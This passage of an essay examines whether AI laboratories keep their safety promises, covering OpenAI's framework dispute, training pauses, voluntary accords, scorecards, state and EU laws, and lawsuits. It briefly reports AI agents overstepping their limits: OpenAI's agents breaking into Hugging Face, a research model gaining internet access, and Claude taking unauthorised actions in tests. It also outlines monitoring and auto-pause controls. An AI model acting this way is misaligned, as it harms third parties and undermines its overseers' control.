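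The wording of that framework became a problem in February 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it rated "High" for cybersecurity. Gallagher, whose organisation, The Midas Project, tracks breaches of company safety policies, argues that the rating should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. OpenAI acknowledged in its safety report that its measures might not appear to meet the standard. In its defence, it called the framework's wording "ambiguous". It said it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that could also act autonomously over long periods, and that it had no robust way to measure that ability.

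OpenAI's reading makes some sense, since a model that can't act for long on its own has less opportunity to do damage. OpenAI had also disclosed the problem itself. But two outside critics, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, concluded that the wording was unambiguous. Even on OpenAI's reading, the safeguard depended on an ability that the company could not test for, and it treated the lack of a test as a reason to go ahead. No independent body could settle the matter before the release.

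OpenAI's rules of November 2026 would make this harder to repeat. They require a safety case (an argument from evidence that a system is safe) and a review before a model passes from research to staff use and again before release. A gap in the evidence should then count against going ahead. OpenAI also ended live internet access while training its most advanced models and built a central system that can halt a job's output within 35 seconds.

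### When the companies did hold back

OpenAI wrote those rules after stopping work twice. In August 2026 it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a month after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October because a research model gained limited access to the internet. Between the two pauses, Fortune (2026) described new monitoring tools at OpenAI that alert safety staff within 30 minutes of worrying activity and automatically pause the model if nobody resolves the alert in time.

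Anthropic also paused some training that summer, after Claude took unauthorised actions in security tests. It had been moving about 150 product engineers to security work since April. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that each reassigned team had to meet set security criteria before going back. Axios adds that neither company was stopping altogether.

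The companies lost days or weeks of work on their most valuable products to these pauses, which counts against the view that a commercial laboratory will never hold back. But a threshold is meant to stop a laboratory before something goes wrong, and each of these pauses came after an incident, somewhat as YouTube removed its channels after Bridle's essay.

Anthropic's delay in November is harder to classify. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company postponed pre-training, the long first stage of training, for its next model until at least January. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, called a six-week delay "very substantial", according to *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026), and more than 100 staff were to move to safety work. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models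 to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models. It did this less than three weeks after declaring its research threshold met, although its policy did not require a pause at that point. It was also under mounting criticism from the AI safety community, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026), and its shares rose on the news. One share-price movement is weak evidence, but it suggests that investors didn't see the delay as a disaster.

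In its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic kept a promise despite outside pressure to drop it. In February 2026, the same week as version 3.0, it refused to lift two limits on military use of Claude, one on mass surveillance of Americans and one on fully autonomous weapons, putting at risk a contract worth up to $200 million. The Defense Department designated it a supply-chain risk, which also threatened its business with other military contractors, and Anthropic sued. Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge*, citing Axios, reports that Anthropic's app rose to the top of Apple's download charts within days, but the company could hardly have counted on that commercial reward when it refused. The dispute is the best evidence here that a company will sometimes risk business for a principle, although turning down a customer's demand is a smaller sacrifice than halting its own research.

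### A gap that pays, or a race nobody can leave

These histories fit two explanations. Slee's is that a company profits from seeming more careful than it is, which would tempt even a monopolist. Anthropic's own explanation depends on rivals. According to Quartz (2026), it argued in June 2026 that one laboratory pausing alone would only change who leads the field. A credible slowdown would need several laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions and be able to check on each other.

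A simple game illustrates Anthropic's explanation. Suppose two laboratories each get 3 if both hold back and 1 if both race, and a laboratory that holds back alone gets 0. Each should then race if it expects the other to. If a laboratory that races alone gets 2, each will hold back as long as it trusts the other to, and reliable inspection may be enough. If it gets 4, each will race whatever the other does, unless racing carries a penalty of more than 1. Anthropic describes something closer to the second case when it writes that "the incentive to defect quietly is enormous".

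The two explanations predict different behaviour. A company that profits from the gap between what it promises and what it does is likely to keep its promise on paper, weaken it quietly through reinterpretation, and continue even if its rivals become more careful. A company forced to retreat by competition is likely to admit that it is retreating, ask for rules that bind everybody, and restore its safeguards once others match them.

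Version 3.0 looks more like a result of the race. Anthropic announced the change and gave its reasons, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the company's chief executive asks for legislation that includes speed limits. Other facts fit Slee's account better. OpenAI found an ambiguity in its rule when a model was ready to ship. Gallagher points out that Anthropic had written a separate, much thinner document to comply with California's safety law, which left its detailed promises voluntary. That comes close to what Slee calls regulatory arbitrage.

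Amodei also describes a force that works against both explanations. Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them, and he reports that those companies then almost always take more interest in it. If so, keeping a promise can help a company recruit, and other companies can follow its example. He offers no figures, and he has an interest in believing this. He still considers a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, but the six-week delay shows that Anthropic did not think every unilateral slowdown was futile, so a company can't use the race to excuse every promise it drops.

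The remedies differ as well. If companies profit from the gap between what they promise and what they do, someone outside has to compare the two. That would do little about a race, because an auditor who checked Anthropic against version 3.0 would not count dropping the pause as a breach. A race calls for rules that bind all the laboratories at once. But if each laboratory still decides whether its own model has crossed the line, it will have the same reason as before to decide that it hasn't.

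## Who checks the promises and who can enforce them

Slee does not expect companies to give up the power to judge their own conduct. He writes that platforms have an incentive "to take ownership of the problem, but not to fix it", because taking ownership helps them ward off regulation. He therefore wants outside action, and sketches four forms it could take near the end of the chapter.

### Slee's remedies

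Slee begins with Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act, which protects online platforms from most liability for what their users post. He would revise it and similar laws elsewhere. He borrows the idea of a "least cost avoider", the party best placed to prevent a harm, from the legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron. Suppose disturbing videos do $50 million of harm, which YouTube could prevent for $10 million and parents for $30 million. YouTube saves $10 million by doing nothing if it isn't liable, but saves $40 million by acting if it is liable for all of the harm.

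Liability is the remedy that carries over most easily to AI laboratories. They may already be more exposed than YouTube was, because Section 230 covers content that other people provide, and a chatbot writes its own answers. But liability deters less well as the harm grows, because a company worth $500 billion can lose no more from a $10 trillion catastrophe than from a $1 trillion one.

Slee also suggests limiting the data that people may use in important decisions. Criminal courts don't let statistical prediction decide guilt. One reason is that people shouldn't be punished for traits they can't control, even if those traits correlate with crime. Another is that people would have to work to lower their risk scores. Banning the use of a trait removes any reward for faking it, but makes decisions somewhat less accurate. Slee admits that parole and sentencing were moving toward statistical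 prediction.

His third remedy comes from competition law. A company that owns a ranking system and also sells services through it can favour its own services, so a regulator might separate the two businesses, as airports are separate from airlines. This would weaken one motive for bending the rules, but sellers would still game the ranking. The nearest equivalent for an AI laboratory would be separating the people who test a model from the people who sell it, though Slee doesn't propose this.

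Finally, he points to Wikipedia, the only non-profit among the largest websites, which has suffered much less from these problems. He had expected its quality to collapse. He guesses that it hasn't because anonymous contributors have less to gain from promoting themselves, or because little on Wikipedia goes viral.

### The case for letting companies lead

Jade Leung, then a researcher on AI governance at Oxford, reached nearly the opposite conclusion from similar premises. In a transcribed talk, *Why Companies Should be Leading on AI Governance* (Leung 2019), she argues that governments are ill-equipped to lead at first, and that private laboratories are better placed and have selfish reasons to lead well. She assumes only that companies care about profit.

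She argues that governments tend to clamp down early out of fear or act too late, because technology moves faster than legislation, its effects cross borders, and "governments are not the most technology-literate institutions". Companies, in her view, have the experts, see new developments first and already operate worldwide.

Events have given this some support. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Mike Johnson, Speaker of the US House of Representatives, described a House AI task force's proposals as "rendered obsolete", partly by advances in the technology. But governments can also move quickly. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, reports in its *AI Safety Index* (2026) that the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic's Fable 5 suspended within days of its release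 that June, citing national security. Leung might call that a clampdown out of fear. Governments can also hire experts. Leung later became chief technology officer of the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests the laboratories' models.

Leung and Slee disagree mostly about incentives. Leung argues that a company will behave as a good regulator would want, both to avoid having something worse imposed on it and because it fears losing customers and staff. Slee expects such a company to do just enough to look responsible. Which of them is right depends on whether outsiders can tell if a company is governing itself well or only appearing to, and on whether the threat of regulation is credible. Anthropic gave Washington's turn against regulation as one reason for weakening its policy, which suggests that the incentive Leung describes weakens when regulation becomes less likely.

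Her best example is the companies that make DNA to order. They voluntarily began screening customers for malicious intent, and a couple of years later screening became US policy. She expects companies to lead in this way and governments to follow. But she concedes that companies can't pass laws and that monitoring often needs a third party. She also says that some companies "really just don't" care and can get away with it.

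### Scoring the White House commitments

Third parties have since tried to do that monitoring. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored the 16 companies that eventually signed the 2023 commitments. They used the wording of the eight commitments to write 30 yes-or-no indicators, then looked for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two of the researchers scored every company separately and agreed 75.6% of the time. The whole team resolved the disagreements.

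The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, or 25 of the 30 indicators, and Apple last with 13%, though Apple had signed a year after the first group. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would need to copy it. The average there was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. (One table of results gives 23%, because it credits Palantir with full marks where the text gives it zero.)

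A zero means that Wang and colleagues did not find enough public evidence that a company kept its promise, not that the company broke it. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish such evidence. A company might protect its weights well and say nothing about it, because a detailed account of its defences could help a thief. Some of the companies barely develop models, so they had few weights to protect.

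High scores can mislead too. The average score for marking AI-generated content was 92%, but many companies got full scores because they made no audio or image models and so had nothing to mark. Meta's work with child-safety organisations earned it the point for protecting children, even though the encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse.

The scores also cannot show that signing changed what a company did, because Wang and colleagues did not measure the companies before they signed or compare them with similar companies that never signed. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, against 45% for those that signed that September, but the first group may already have been more careful or more open about their work. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report after six months on what they did for each commitment and whether it was new.

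The scores fit Slee's account of which promises are profitable. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces, since capabilities help sell a model. Only Google and Inflection showed that they had given their trust and safety teams enough resources or authority. Keeping that promise could cost money, because such a team might delay a product.

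### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute grades companies on a wider range of conduct. For its Summer 2026 index, it collected evidence up to 3 June on nine companies across 37 indicators, from tests for dangerous capabilities to the treatment of whistleblowers. It also sent the companies a survey, which five answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas, with no fixed weights for the indicators, and the institute averaged the grades.

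| Company | Overall grade | Score out of 4.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 |
| xAI | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 |

The institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own as they approached a danger line. It also noted that newer calls for a joint pause don't define what would trigger one, what would end it or who would decide. Anthropic dropped its pause pledge but kept its overall grade of C+ from the previous index, perhaps partly because a pledge is a small part of what the panel graded.

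The index also shows how hard it is to check promises about how customers use a model. Anthropic had defended its limits on military use in a dispute with the Pentagon, but when reporters asked about its possible role in a military strike that reportedly killed around 120 children, Dario Amodei conceded that he didn't know how the system had been used. He maintained that the use did not cross the company's red lines, because a human had made the final decision. If the company doesn't know how its model was used, an outside group that reads its policies has little chance of finding out.

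The institute admits that it can't verify the companies' claims and has to assume their official reports are truthful. It also isn't neutral. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that the institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic risk and that several of its panellists share its concerns. One of the 37 indicators records whether a company endorsed an October 2025 call, organised by the institute itself, to prohibit superintelligence for now. Mistral objected that the index penalises companies that release their models' weights, a practice that lets customers add their own safety controls. These are reasons to put less weight on the exact grades, but they cast little doubt on the finding about pause pledges, which anybody can check by comparing the old and new documents.

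The Future of Life Institute (2026) says it wants its index to use reputation to counter the pressure to put profit before safety. This is Leung's incentive from public opinion, and it seems to work unevenly. Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, told Axios that the survey was affecting discussions inside companies. But xAI, which had answered earlier surveys, didn't answer this one and fell from fourth place to seventh.

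### New promises in 2026

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed another set of voluntary commitments at the White House, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. Each company should have internal controls on its models, an internal team to check the controls, an independent outside auditor to assess them, and an independent board committee to oversee all of this and make sure problems are fixed.

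The accord created no new legal duties. President Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. The accord allows that governments might eventually turn the measures into law. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomed the accord in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* as a path towards a standard for self-regulation, but noted that other questions about governing these models remained open.

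In December the companies added dates to their pledges. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that by 31 December each is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January each is to have minimum standards for those controls and aim to hold its board committee's first compliance review. Outsiders could check most of this, which makes it more precise than the 2023 commitments. But the pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Each company also hires its own auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to keep the company happy.

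The federal government's reviews were harder to follow. In a September letter published by the advocacy group ARI (2026), a coalition asked Trump to release the voluntary framework under which the government reviews frontier models. If the framework stays confidential, the public can't tell whether a company has met it.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November. According to Nichols (2026), in *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, the governments behind it were France, Canada, Bahrain, Finland, Norway and the Netherlands. Ten companies signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. Google, Meta, the United States and China did not. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) acknowledges that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone.

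The companies that signed the Paris Call promised shutdown mechanisms, shared alerts about serious incidents, and outside testing "where appropriate". The call sets no deadlines or common limit on risk. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the French safety group CeSIA complained that the call lacks enforcement power.

### Laws that hold companies to their own rules

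California, New York and the European Union have made parts of safety frameworks compulsory. California's law, SB 53, applies its main duties to companies that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These companies must publish a safety framework and follow it. New York's RAISE Act is similar. The EU's AI Act sets broader duties for the most capable general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice gives companies one way to meet them.

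| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties August 2025, fines August 2026 |
| Main duty | Publish a framework and follow it | Much the same | Assess and reduce systemic risks |
| Serious incidents | Report in 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Report in 72 hours | Report in 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
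| Left to the company | Thresholds and safeguards | Thresholds and safeguards | How much risk is acceptable |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

As Leung predicted, companies wrote frameworks first and governments then required them. These laws also change the legal status of a framework. Under SB 53, a company breaks the law if it violates its own published rules or makes a materially false statement about following them.

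This gives a cautious lawyer a reason to promise less, which may explain why the document Anthropic wrote for California is thinner. SB 53 also lets a company amend its framework if it publishes the change and the reasons for it within 30 days. The Future of Life Institute found that five companies had published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached, but that these sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides.

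The EU code comes closest to a binding pause. Signatories agree to go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable by their own criteria, set in advance. They make the first judgement, but the European Commission can demand information and evaluate the model itself. Meta refused to sign the code in 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Both still have to comply with the Act.

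The fines differ even more than the duties. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, California's maximum fine for one violation is $1 million, or 0.002% of revenue, while the EU's maximum is $1.5 billion, or 3%. Delaying an important model by a day could easily cost more than the Californian fine, so SB 53 probably depends more on publicity and its whistleblower protections than on fines.

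There has been little enforcement so far. The Commission has been able to fine these companies for only four months, and New York's law has yet to take effect. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex broke SB 53. The law doesn't settle what the disputed wording in OpenAI's framework means, but it lets California's attorney general ask a court to decide.

### Inquiries and lawsuits

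Older laws may cover some of the promises that the new ones miss. The Federal Trade Commission, which can act against companies that deceive consumers, subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an inquiry that began in summer 2026. *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, 2026) reports that the agency sought documents on incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. It later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Even a voluntary promise can matter in such a case, because a company that advertises a safeguard it doesn't have may be deceiving its customers. But a company that honestly announced it had dropped the safeguard would usually have a defence, so this kind of law works better against companies that abandon their promises secretly than against those that do so openly.

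The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents led to a more direct test of liability. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, 2026, *California sues OpenAI*). Duball describes an earlier class action in which the plaintiffs rely on a computer-access statute and argue that the agents' autonomy doesn't excuse OpenAI. If that argument succeeds, companies will have a strong reason to control their agents whatever their frameworks promise.

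Lawsuits can also uncover information that an index can't, because courts can order companies to hand over internal records. Duball cites a New York Times report, based on company emails, that OpenAI ignored staff's security concerns months before the break-in. That evidence would not appear in a survey the company fills in about itself. Even before any verdict, Anthropic warned investors about its potential liability, citing "significant and unpredictable legal claims" in its prospectus.

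Competition law, which Slee hoped would help, may hinder a joint slowdown. In September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement. The Associated Press (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* that Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said safety work need not wait for one. The suit may fail, since saying similar things in public isn't the same as making an agreement. But a company that wants to keep racing can now cite the legal risk of stopping together. A legal limit on the pace of development would avoid this problem, because each company would be obeying the government rather than making an agreement with its rivals.

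### Unusual owners

OpenAI and Anthropic both have structures meant to restrain the profit motive, so they are a partial test of Slee's hope for alternatives to the ordinary firm. A non-profit foundation appoints the board of OpenAI's for-profit company. At Anthropic, a trust whose members may not directly hold company stock elects most of the board, but the founders control 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else, according to Fortune's October 2026 report on the company's stock-market filing. The Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic a B for governance, the highest grade in that area, and OpenAI a C. Neither structure stopped its company from weakening its pledge to pause. That doesn't refute Slee, because both companies still compete for customers and raise sums from investors that donations, which pay for most of Wikipedia, could hardly match.
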